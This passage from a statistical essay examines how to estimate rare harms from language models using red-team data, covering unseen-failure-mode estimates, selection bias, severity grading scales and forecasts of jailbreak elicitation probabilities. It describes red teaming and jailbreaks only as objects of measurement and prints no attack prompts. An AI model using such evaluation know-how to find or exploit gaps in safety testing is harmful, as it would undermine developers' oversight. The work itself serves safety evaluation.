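Fisher's disagreement with Preston also recurs here. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that elicitation probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1. When the probabilities are small, the Beta is very close to Fisher's gamma distribution, so the counts of harmful answers nearly follow his negative binomial. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) instead fits a log-normal, which on two models had less than half the Beta's error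 in predicting the share of prompts still unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts.

That argument is about the lower tail, which holds the prompts that almost never work. At the upper end, elicitation probability cannot exceed 1. Jones and colleagues use the prompts nearest that limit to forecast failures in deployment, but elicitation probability measures how readily a harm appears, not how severe it is. A prompt that gets a rude joke half the time has a far higher elicitation probability than one that gets usable instructions for a weapon once in 10,000 tries.

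Severity comes in only if the definition of the behaviour includes it. Suppose B(o) = 1 means that the output has a severity above x. Then the average of p(q) over prompts is S(x), the survival function that the developer wants. This average depends on which prompts go into it, so S(x) must be defined with respect to a stated distribution of prompts, called the reference distribution. The same model can have a very different S(x) for prompts from customers than for prompts from attackers.

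Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values are specific to the prompts they chose. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about attack success rates in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They treat these rates as estimates of a probability defined partly by a distribution of harmful goals. In their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts independently from the same instruction. This gave them a random sample, but from an artificial population, and their forecasts assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts.

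### Failure modes as species

A developer may care more about kinds of failure than about individual prompts. In that case, each failure mode is a species, and each separate discovery of it is an individual. A mode's abundance is the probability that a random trial produces it, and the unseen species are the modes nobody has found.

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is a simple way to estimate the total probability of those unseen modes. It is the number of modes seen exactly once divided by the number of trials (Lee and Böhme, 2024, *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*). If 1,000 random trials turn up 12 failure modes exactly once each, the chance that the next trial will produce a new mode is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

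If a mode has probability p, the chance that n trials miss it and the next one finds it is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n trials is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, or p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ after dividing by n. These two quantities are nearly equal for a rare mode, and adding them up over all modes gives the estimate. The estimate doesn't depend on any assumption about how common the modes are, but it does require independent trials from a fixed distribution. Trials that produce no harm also count, as one very common class.

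The standard error is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where n is the number of trials and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of modes seen once and twice. With 12 modes seen once and 6 seen twice in 1,000 trials, it is about half a percentage point. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much weaker. For 1,000 trials, the one in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), from work by McAllester and Ortiz, implies only that the true chance is within 16 percentage points of the estimate, with 95% probability.

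The same counts can forecast how many new species a longer search would find. In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016) describe how Corbet asked Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years in Malaya. Alternately adding and subtracting the numbers of species caught once, twice, three times and so on gives 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75. This method works if the second search is no longer than the first. For longer searches, the later terms grow so fast that the sum becomes useless. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can reliably forecast beyond a certain multiple of the original sample size n, and that this multiple grows with log n.

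In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) goes further by assuming a power law for the rarest species. Suppose the developer knows of 40 modes, including the 12 seen once. Eriksson's formula predicts about 40 more if the developer extends testing to 10,000 trials, whereas a log-series with the same counts predicts about 28. The shape of a tail therefore matters here too, but this tail describes how rare the modes are rather than how severe.

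None of these estimates measures how severe a new mode would be. The formulas use only counts, so the result would be 1.2% whether the undiscovered modes were all trivial or one of them was catastrophic. That figure is also an upper bound on the probability of a new severe mode, which can't be more likely than a new mode of any kind. But the bound is 12,000 times the probability of a one-in-a-million harm, so it is too loose to help with harms that rare.

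The developer could account for severity by adding up the severities of the 12 modes seen once and dividing by 1,000. By the same argument as before, this estimates the expected harm per trial from undiscovered modes, if each mode has a fixed severity. The estimate is correct on average but can be badly wrong for any one file. A mode with a probability of one in a million and a severity of a million adds 1 to the expected harm per trial, yet 999 out of 1,000 files of this size would not contain it.

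The estimate also depends on how the developer sorts outputs into modes. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) grouped successful attacks with a clustering program and found 14 clusters of harmful requests with a cautious search and 24 narrower ones with a more aggressive search. The program required at least 15 attacks per cluster. That minimum is reasonable for describing the main themes, but no cluster can have a single member, so a Good–Turing estimate from those clusters would always be zero.

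### Software testing and adaptive search

Software engineers have already tried this matching on ordinary programs. A fuzzer is a tool that feeds a program many generated inputs to find faults. In *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), each input is an individual, the program's input space is the community, and a species is whatever the tester wants to discover, such as a path through the code or a crash. A species is abundant if the fuzzer is likely to generate an input that belongs to it.

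When a long run has found no bugs, testers can still report an upper bound on the probability that the next input triggers an unknown bug. That probability can't exceed the probability that the input does something new, which the Good–Turing method estimates. Böhme tested this approach on six open-source programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and found that the estimates had reasonably low bias and improved as testing went on.

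The fuzzer in those tests, AFL, does not sample from a fixed distribution. It builds new inputs from earlier ones that did well, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises as the search gets closer to it. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that this adaptive bias makes estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who relied on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. The paper proposed new estimators that allow for the bias.

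Automated red teaming often searches adaptively too. The aggressive search in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* covered about as many categories of harm as the cautious one but concentrated more on medical and health themes. Applying Good–Turing to the results of such a search would probably give too low an estimate, for the same reason as in fuzzing.

The opposite error arises when one trial reveals several species at once, which *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes can happen with a single input. In an invented example from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), the hundredth run of a program enters a long stretch of new code. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good–Turing estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain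 at least one element seen only once. There are three, so the estimate becomes 0.03. A harmful answer that combines a privacy breach with medical misinformation needs to be counted the same way.

### Events as species

The remaining matching treats each harmful event as a species and its severity as the abundance. It is the only one of the three in which the abundance distribution is what the developer wants to know, but the sampling theory doesn't fit.

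Each record in a file of harmful outputs is a whole event. If the file is a random sample, every event has the same chance of being in it, whatever its severity, and the worst events are missing only because there are so few of them. A species survey that uses traps is different because traps catch individuals, so more abundant species are more likely to appear.

In the earlier example of 1,000 species, with a median abundance of 100 and σ = 2, the most common species would typically have about 60,000 individuals. An ecologist who sampled 1% of all individuals would catch about 600 of them but miss 412 of the rarer species. An ecologist who instead picked 1% of the species and counted every individual in them would have ten exact abundances. The largest would typically be about 2,000, and there would be only a 1% chance that the ten included the most common species.

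So Preston's veil doesn't explain why a short list of harms lacks extreme cases, and correcting for it would not recover them. Corrections for thinning don't help either, because they adjust partial counts, and a random sample of fully observed events has none.

The ecological theory does apply when each event is only partly observed. Suppose severity is the number of people an AI-assisted scam defrauds, and each victim has a 1% chance of reporting it. A scam with 10 victims then has a 90% chance of producing no reports, while one with 1,000 victims produces about ten on average. Levina and Priesemann's disease outbreaks with unreported cases are partly observed in the same way. A short list of scams would probably also lack the largest ones, so the developer would face both problems. Thinning doesn't affect a rater's grade for a single output, because the grade isn't a count of individuals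 who might go unobserved.

### How red teams choose what to test

Red teams have good reasons not to sample at random. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team starts from the harms a product could cause and works backwards to ways of causing them. The team avoids attacks that are unlikely to work, such as sending encoded instructions to a model too small to decode them. One of the paper's lessons is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". Chouldechova and colleagues likewise accept that much red teaming serves as an "existence proof" that a failure can happen.

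Some teams still report a distribution. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists "severity distribution" among its measures and calculates it from prompts the system generated or refined during the search. This is a useful summary of what the search found, but not an estimate of severity among the outputs users would see.

Testers' interests also affect what the data contain. In a red-teaming challenge that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses, 51.0% of the dialogues used impersonation or fictional scenarios, but a different family of attacks had the highest success rate, 17.2%. Careful planning introduces a different bias. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) suggests that the main aim of red teaming is to cover the whole "harm surface", and a team that pursues this aim will give rare kinds of harm far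 more attention than their frequency warrants.

Stopping after the first success also distorts the record because every prompt that works then has exactly one harmful answer, whether it works half the time or once in 400 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. If the tester records the number of attempts, dividing one by that number overestimates the elicitation probability on average. For this prompt, the estimate averages about 4.7%, nearly five times too high. The tester could fix this by continuing to the second success and dividing one by the total number of attempts minus one, which gives the correct probability on average. Stopping early also means that the record contains only the first harmful answer to each prompt, and a later one might have been much worse.

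Near-duplicates are common because a tester who finds a prompt that works often tries variations on it. If testers follow up six of the 12 modes seen once with a few paraphrases each, those six no longer count as seen once, and the Good–Turing estimate falls from 1.2% to about 0.6% although nobody has learned anything about the undiscovered modes. Eriksson points out that butterflies cluster too, so days of collecting are more plausibly independent than individual specimens are. The red-team equivalent would be to treat each line of attack as one observation. Duplicates also make severity data look more informative than they are. If 500 exceedances consist of 50 outputs with ten copies each, the standard error of the tail exponent is about three times what the usual formula gives.

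### How selection changes the tail exponent

If a red team finds severe outputs more easily than mild ones, its data make the tail look heavier. Suppose 10,000 harmful outputs have a power-law tail with α = 1 starting at a severity of 1, so that each tenfold rise in severity leaves a tenth as many outputs at or above that level. Suppose also that each tenfold rise multiplies an output's chance of entering the red-team data by √10, or about 3.2.

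| Severity | Outputs in the population | Chance of entering the file | Expected number in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
| 10 to 100 | 900 | 3.2% | 28 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9 | 32% | 3 |

In the file, each band has about a third as many outputs as the one before it, instead of a tenth. An analyst who mistook the file for a random sample would estimate α at about 0.5.

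If the chance of selection is proportional to severity raised to the power γ, the fitted exponent falls from α to α − γ. With γ = 0.5, the exponent of 1.10 in the worked example becomes 0.60. If the analyst still assumes that 10% of outputs have a severity above 13, the estimated severity of the one-in-a-million output rises from $450 million to about $2.8 trillion.

The same selection has a milder effect on a log-normal, which remains log-normal with the same σ. Its median is multiplied by e^(γσ²), which is about 7.4 when γ = 0.5 and σ = 2. This kind of selection therefore distorts the forecast but does not turn one family into the other.

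Other kinds of selection can disguise the tail's shape. Take the log-normal from the worked example, with σ = 2, and consider only outputs above the 90th percentile. Suppose the red team's chance of finding an output rises with severity in proportion to exp(y²/8), where y is the natural log of the output's severity divided by that threshold. The team is then about twice as likely to find an output ten times as severe as the threshold as it is to find one at the threshold, and about 14 times as likely to find one a hundred times as severe. This selection exactly cancels the log-normal's curvature on a log-log plot, so the severities in the red team's file follow a power law with α = 0.64. The analyst sees only the product of the population's density and the chance of selection. Without outside information about that chance, no test on the severities can separate the two, however large the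 file.

A red team can reply that selection is harmless if it knows the probabilities. Each output then counts as one divided by its chance of entering the file, so the 90 outputs in the lowest band stand for 9,000 and the 9 in the third band for 90. Hill's estimator becomes a weighted average,

1/α = Σ wᵢ ln(xᵢ/u) / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is one divided by the chance of selecting output i. This recovers the original exponent of 1. Selection can even help, because the file in the table has about 12 outputs with a severity above 100, while a random sample of the same size would have one or two. Survey statisticians oversample rare groups for this reason, and sampling with known probabilities could do the same for severe harms.

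The reply is correct, but few red-team files contain the necessary probabilities. A program that picks prompts by a random rule can record the chance of each pick, even if the rule changes during the search, but a person who thinks of a clever prompt can't say how likely they were to think of it. Guessing γ doesn't help enough, because any error in it carries over in full to the estimated exponent. If selection really follows γ = 0.5 and the analyst corrects for 0.3, the estimate of α is still too low by 0.2. And if the red team had no chance of trying some prompts, no weighting can recover the harms those prompts would have produced.

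## Severity scores and whether they can have a tail

Every method for estimating a tail exponent treats severity as a quantity, but in most red-team datasets severity is a grade that a person or a language model assigned by comparing the output with a written rubric. Hill's estimator uses ratios of severities, so applying it to grades assumes that an output graded 4 is twice as harmful as one graded 2, which few rubrics give any reason to believe.

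### Grades and quantities

A scale is ordinal if only the order of its values means anything, as with "minor", "serious" and "catastrophic". On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences also mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. A ratio scale has a true zero as well, so one value can be twice another, as with deaths or dollars.

Log-normal and power-law tails are both defined by ratios between severities, so severity must be measured on a ratio scale. An interval scale isn't enough, because moving its zero changes the fitted exponent, as Belzile and Davison noted.

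With an ordinal scale, the analyst is free to swap the labels for any others in the same order. Suppose X is a severity with a continuous distribution and survival function S. The relabelled severity

Y = S(X)^(−1/α)

rises whenever X does, so it puts the outputs in the same order. But the probability that Y exceeds y is exactly y^(−α), a power law with whatever exponent the analyst chose. A similar formula makes the same outputs log-normal. If the order is all we know, the tail family is a fact about the labels and not about the harm.

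A scale with a ceiling, such as 0 to 4, causes a separate problem because it has no far tail to describe. Deaths have a ceiling too, the world's population, but it is so far above nearly all data that it makes no practical difference. Eshra and colleagues use one measure of each kind. They measure runaway responses by the number of tokens (word fragments) generated, which is a ratio scale, and repetitive responses by a score between 0 and 1, so the most repetitive response possible never scores far above a fairly repetitive one. *SHARP* (2026), a study of social harms, reports that a bounded measure, the probability of any harm, quickly saturates among the worst outputs, and uses a logarithmic measure of risk as its main one instead.

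### Logarithms change the family

People who write rubrics often intend each level to be several times worse than the last, which makes the grade roughly the logarithm of the harm. The logarithm of a power-law variable is exponentially distributed, as the log-excesses showed, and the logarithm of a log-normal variable is normally distributed by definition. The same set of grades therefore implies different tails depending on how much more harm each added point represents.

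| Distribution of the scores | Harm, if proportional to the score | Harm, if each point multiplies it by a fixed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Log-normal |
| Exponential | Exponential | Power law |
| Log-normal | Log-normal | Heavier than any power law |
| Power law | Power law | Heavier than any power law |

The exponent also depends on the size of the factor. Suppose the share of outputs at or above a score falls tenfold every 1/b points, and each point multiplies harm by k. Harm then has a power-law tail with

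α = b / log₁₀ k

With b = 1, the same scores give an α of 3.3 if each point doubles the harm, 1 if each point multiplies it by 10, and 0.5 if each point multiplies it by 100. Moving from a one-in-100 output to a one-in-a-million output then multiplies the harm by 16, 10,000 or 100 million, respectively.

### ERRORQUAKE

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) fitted tail shapes to severity scores for 21 open-weight language models. Each model answered 10,000 questions that another language model had written across eight subjects and five difficulty levels. The study concerns factual errors rather than red-team harms, though some of the harder questions contain traps meant to make a model confidently invent an answer.

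Two language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A score of 0.5 means a trivial imprecision, 2.0 a substantive mistake such as the wrong year for a major event, and 4.0 a largely invented answer, such as a description of a court case that never happened. If the two scores were within a point of each other, Wang used their average. Otherwise a third judge scored the answer and Wang took the median.

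Wang then fitted five families to each model's scores above zero and chose between them with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models, a truncated power law for 4 and an exponential for 4. Neither a pure power law nor a log-normal fitted best for any model. The best-fitting family had a decisive lead for 17 of the 21 models, judged by Vuong's test or by a large gap in the criterion.

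It would be easy to read this as evidence against both of the tails that matter for AI harm, but these are fits to scores. Wang summarises each model by a slope, b, from the Gutenberg–Richter law of earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(M ≥ m) = a − bm

N is the number of events with magnitude m or more. *SeismoStats* (2025) puts the long-term global value of b at around one, so lowering m by one unit gives about ten times as many earthquakes. Under this law, magnitudes follow an exponential distribution. The law implies a power law for the physical size of earthquakes only because seismologists define magnitude as a logarithm. One unit of magnitude corresponds to about 32 times the energy, so b = 1 implies an α of about 2/3 for energy.

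ERRORQUAKE's scale has no such definition. Its anchors describe how wrong an answer is, not how much it would harm someone who relied on it. An invented book can score 4.0, while the wrong dose of a common medicine, which could kill, would probably score about 3.0. Wang's claim that the consequences of errors can differ by orders of magnitude is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much more harm each additional point represents.

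If each point did multiply harm by a fixed factor, the four exponential fits would mean power laws in harm. The pure power law in scores that Wang rejected would have a heavier tail in harm than any power law, so rejecting it would not count against a power law in harm. A log-normal in harm would appear as a normal distribution of scores, which was not one of the five candidates, so on this reading the study never compared the two tails.

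The stretched exponential comes closest to filling the gap. Its tail is exponential when its shape parameter β is 1 and falls off roughly like a normal tail when β is near 2. If the severity score is the logarithm of harm, the tail of harm is lighter than any power law when β is above 1 and heavier than any power law when β is below 1.

Wang's slopes get steeper at higher scores for all 14 dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token). For Gemma-3-27B, b is 0.61 when fitted from 0.5 upwards and 0.76 when fitted from 1.5. A curve that steepens like this falls faster than an exponential, so if the score is logarithmic in harm, the tail looks more like a log-normal than a power law. Wang calls the scores heavy-tailed, meaning that they fall more slowly than an exponential, partly because a family other than the exponential fitted 17 models best. But a stretched exponential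 can fall faster or slower than an exponential, so this count doesn't establish that the scores are heavy-tailed. The ceiling at 4 and the judges' habits also affect the curve's shape, so the steepening is weak evidence about harm even if the score is logarithmic. If it isn't, the fits are not evidence about which tail harm has.

### Slopes from different parts of the scale

Wang's main finding is that models with the same error rate can have different severity slopes. Of the 210 pairs of models, 31 had error rates within five percentage points of each other and 95% intervals for b that did not overlap. The number was 85 with scores that Wang describes as a human consensus. The leading example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both made errors on 58.6% of questions in an earlier run of 4,000 questions but had slopes of 0.66 and 1.12.

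Those slopes were fitted to different parts of the scale. Wang set a separate threshold for each model using Clauset and colleagues' method, and the published counts imply thresholds of 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral. Fitting both from 2.5 gives slopes of about 0.93 and 1.12, roughly one standard error apart. Both models produced answers scoring 3.0 or more at the same rate, about 4,260 per million. The broader finding holds up better than this example. With the same threshold for every model, Wang still found 22 pairs at 1.5, 38 at 2.0 and 27 at 2.5, though only 2 at 3.0.

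The choice of threshold matters even more for the claim that larger models have heavier severity tails. With a separate threshold for each model, the rank correlation between a dense model's size and its b was −0.56, so larger models tended to have shallower slopes. When Wang used the same threshold for every model, the correlation was +0.79 at a threshold of 0.5 and +0.84 at 1.5. Wang interprets the negative correlation as describing the upper tail and the positive ones as describing the bulk of the errors.

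However, the published counts give a correlation of about +0.7 when every dense model is fitted from the same threshold of 2.5, well into the upper part of the scale. The share of severe errors is consistent with this. About 12% of the errors of Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smallest models, scored 3.0 or more, compared with about 1% for Gemma-3-27B and for Seed-OSS-36B, the largest dense model. The negative correlation probably comes from comparing models fitted from different thresholds.

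The positive correlation may not reflect model size either. For several small models, the second judge often failed to return a score. Phi-3.5-mini had two scores for only 95 of 4,000 answers. Judges rarely give half points, but the average of two judges' scores is often a half point. In Phi's results, about 18% of answers scored 2.0, while only 0.5% scored 1.5 and 0.33% scored 2.5. A smooth distribution would not have such spikes, and Phi's slope depends heavily on which side of a spike the threshold falls.

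Wang also reports a correlation of −0.86 from human scores of 11 dense models, using about 35 answers per model chosen from five bands of severity. Sampling by severity changes the slope, as in the red-team file of the previous section, unless the analyst weights the answers to correct for it.

Another test is closer to what a developer would want to do. Before looking at the results, Wang predicted that the slope fitted to errors on easy questions would forecast the number of severe errors on hard ones. The forecasts ranked the models better than chance, but the correlation was 0.44, below the target of 0.75. Only 4 of the 21 forecasts came within a factor of 1.5 of the true count, and the other 17 were all too low.

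The slopes averaged 0.92 on easy questions and 0.96 on hard ones, so they did not cause the failure. Hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, and the slope on easy questions does not show how many more. Extrapolating from ordinary prompts to adversarial ones has the same problem, because the reference distribution changes along with the severity.

### Errors that judges introduce

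ERRORQUAKE's judges agreed only moderately. Wang measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their scores are unrelated. The correlation was 0.37 for a single judge and 0.55 for the average of two. Three human experts who scored 519 of the answers agreed more closely, at 0.66 for one rater and 0.85 for the average of three.

The judges were also too harsh. An expert checked 340 answers that judges had scored 2.0 and thought a third deserved 0.0 or 0.5, often because the judge had mistaken a wordy answer for an uncertain one. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges gave 2.5 or higher to every answer that a human rated that high, but the human agreed with only 18% of the scores they gave in that range. The slopes from the judges' scores still ranked 15 models much as the human scores did, with a correlation of 0.89.

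A language-model judge can rank responses well and still score them inaccurately. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 set-ups of language-model judges with 4,501 ratings by workers, who had graded AI responses to tasks from their own occupations on a scale of 1 to 9. When the workers rated two responses differently, 25 of the 33 set-ups put them in the same order as the workers at least 60% of the time. But the set-ups' estimates of the share of acceptable responses ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. One judge's scores were on average only 0.12 points higher than the workers', but they were bunched near the cutoff, and it rated 78% of responses acceptable.

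For a tail estimate, the kind of error matters. If the score is logarithmic and exponentially distributed, a judge who adds half a point to every score changes how many outputs exceed a threshold but does not change the slope. Independent random errors also leave the slope unchanged at high thresholds, though with b = 1 and a standard error of half a point, they roughly double the number of outputs above any such threshold.

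If a judge compresses the distances between scores to 83% of their true size, the estimated slope α rises from 1.10 to 1.33. In the worked example, the estimated one-in-a-million harm would then fall from $450 million to about $77 million, if the threshold is still graded correctly.

Gross grading mistakes do even more damage in the far tail. If a judge gives the top grade to one ordinary output in 10,000, each million outputs will include about 100 false extremes, and a developer looking for a one-in-a-million harm would have to find the real one among them. Judges also make the opposite error and miss real harms. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task found 97% of the harmful ones, but three general-purpose language models found 65%, 17% and 6%. If the chance of missing a harm depends on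 its severity, judging is another form of selection and can change the tail's shape, as a red team's search can.

More agreement between judges would not necessarily fix this. *Rating the Raters* (2026) tested whether the steps of several rating scales came in the right order when language models used them. The test used a Rasch model, which estimates where each step falls on an underlying continuous scale. Steps on many of the scales were out of order even though the models agreed closely, as they did when rating violence. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a version of the Rasch model that also estimates how harsh each judge is and doesn't assume equal steps. According to the paper, treating ordinal scores as evenly spaced causes errors that more data cannot remove. A Rasch model can correct the spacing of the grades, but only relative to how raters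 use them, so it can't measure how many dollars or deaths lie between two grades.

### Other scales for AI harm

Some scales tie their levels to quantities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at each of five levels over five years. The research group MIT FutureTech, which published the level definitions, sets the boundaries for financial loss at $10,000, $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion, so most steps are a factor of 100. But the top level starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

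The scale is therefore close to logarithmic in money, but its steps in deaths are much less regular. Level 3 covers 1 to 99 deaths, and level 4 covers 100 to a million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors may not match across kinds of harm, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million that defines the same level. They also stress that the percentages record experts' beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

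A common way to summarise such ratings is to average the levels as if they were evenly spaced, which hides the tail. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* does this. In its example, a risk has probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% from the lowest level to the highest, which gives an average severity of 2.55. On the money scale, that is a loss of a little over $1 million. But if a typical loss at the top level is $1 trillion, the expected loss is about $50 billion, nearly all of it from the 5% chance of catastrophe.

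The AI developer Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that help with cyberattacks. It intends each level to be "several times more serious than the last" but doesn't specify how many times. The level comes from adding scores for how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Adding would be right if each score were the logarithm of a factor and the risk were the product of those factors, but the rubric doesn't ensure this.

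The level also depends on the date. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in 2021 but would score 0 today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. Pooling grades from several years would therefore mix different scales.

Other rubrics are further from measuring an amount of harm. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 using a weighted sum, with 40% of the weight on the share of AI companies and models affected. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) grades personal advice from 1 to 7, with death and complete financial ruin both at 7, so advice that kills a thousand people would get the same grade as advice that kills one.

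*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI study, rates a response as highly harmful if the worst case is severe or if a moderate harm is very likely. This is sensible for deciding what to fix, but it counts probability as part of severity, so an analyst can't use the ratings to plot probability against severity.

Most of these scales have fewer levels than ERRORQUAKE's nine, and Wang found that merging levels greatly changes how models rank by b. The ranking from seven levels had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original, and the ranking from five had 0.16. Wang concludes that users must keep all nine levels, but the human rater in the pilot could reliably distinguish only six. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) merges grades of 0 to 7 into four levels, but its automated grader still did poorly at telling the levels apart because so few responses were harmful.

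### What would calibrate a score

Researchers have checked the nuclear industry's severity scale against measured harm. The International Nuclear Event Scale rates events from 1 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled cost estimates for 174 nuclear accidents, 72 of which had an official rating.

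Damage rose roughly exponentially with the rating, but only by a factor of about 2.7 per level, while the radiation released rose by a factor of about 50. If ratings fell off with b = 1, α would be 1 with the intended factor of ten, 2.3 with the factor measured for damage, and 0.6 with the factor measured for radiation.

The check also revealed problems with the scale itself. Accidents at levels 3 and 4 did not differ significantly in cost, and the Fukushima disaster would have needed a rating of 10.6 to fit the line. Wheatley and colleagues prefer a continuous magnitude, defined as the logarithm of the radiation released. Those magnitudes were exponential between 2 and 5, which does imply a power law for radiation over a thousandfold range, because each unit is a tenfold increase in radiation. Four accidents with magnitudes between 7 and 8 lay well above the exponential fit, and a scale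 that stopped at 5 would have given them all the same score.

A similar check for AI would need outputs with both a grade and a measured harm. Raters could grade the outputs behind known incidents without being told what happened next, and an analyst could plot the logarithm of the harm against the grade. A straight line would support the logarithmic reading and give the value of k. The incidents would have to cover the whole scale, and the analyst would have to account for how seldom harmless outputs become incidents. For outputs that nobody acted on, raters could instead compare two at a time and estimate how many outputs like the milder one would be as bad as one like the worse. These estimates should be consistent when multiplied, so if B is as bad as ten of A, and C is as bad as ten of B, raters should judge C to be as bad as a hundred of A.

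Calibration can't recover differences between outputs that all received the top grade. In ERRORQUAKE's run of 4,000 questions, one answer from GPT-OSS-20B scored 4.0, the top grade. The model's one-in-a-million answer would also score 4.0, however much worse it was. To learn about harms that rare, a developer would have to measure top-grade outputs in a unit with no upper limit.

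## Forecasting the most easily elicited failures

Elicitation probability is the chance that a single answer to a prompt shows a given behaviour. Like a rater's grade, it has a maximum, which is 1. But it has an exact meaning, which most grades lack, and a change of variable turns it into a quantity with no upper limit. Jones and colleagues tested at most 1,000 prompts and used such a variable to forecast how reliably the most effective prompt in a large deployment would elicit a harmful answer. Their study also compares a power-law tail with a log-normal one, although it doesn't describe the comparison that way.

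A developer who tests m prompts may see no harmful answers, even though some of the prompts are more likely to elicit one than others. A prompt that draws only refusals can have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in a thousand. The forecast extends the trend among the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities to estimate Q(n), the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Q(n) is roughly the highest elicitation probability among n prompts.

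### A straight line through ten scores

Jones and colleagues give each prompt a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

where p is its elicitation probability. The score rises with p, from −2.6 at one in a million to 0.4 at one half and 4.6 at 0.99. They sort the m scores and use each score's rank to estimate S, the share of prompts that score higher. Then they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores by least squares:

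ln S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative. Setting S to 1/n gives a forecast score of −(ln n + b)/a, which is then converted back into a probability.

To see which tail this assumes, let y = 1/(−ln p). The score is then simply ln y, and the line becomes

S = e^b · y^a

This is a power law in y with a tail exponent α of −a. y is about 0.22 when p is 0.01, 1.44 when p is 0.5 and 99.5 when p is 0.99, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Doubling y replaces p with its square root, so a p of 10⁻⁸ becomes 10⁻⁴.

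As a baseline, Jones and colleagues assume that the scores are normally distributed, with the mean and standard deviation of all m scores. The score is ln y, so y is log-normal under this assumption. The two methods therefore model y with the same two tails that the worked example of AI harms uses for severity.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. A power law in y through those two points has an α of about 8, and a log-normal through them has a σ of about 0.38.

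| Share of prompts above this probability | Power law in y | Log-normal in y | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 |

Having only ten scores creates more uncertainty than this. The usual standard error of α is α divided by √10, or about a third of its value. Moving α by one standard error either way puts the 1-in-100,000 probability between about 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻³. If both curves agree on the highest tested prompts, the choice of family is a fairly small source of error at this distance.

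### Why expect a straight line?

Jones and colleagues give two reasons. The first is an analogy with the scaling laws of model training, in which the logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Trying more prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so the best prompt might improve in the same way. The second reason comes from extreme value theory. For many distributions, the highest of n values approaches a Gumbel distribution as n grows, and the upper tail of a Gumbel is straight when ln S is plotted against the score.

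The second reason doesn't favour a power law over a log-normal, because the maximum of a normal sample also approaches a Gumbel distribution. With normal scores, a line through the top ten would fit well in any one sample, but its slope would keep steepening as the sample grew. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) therefore add the assumption that the tail stays straight up to the size of the deployment, and they note that normal scores violate this assumption.

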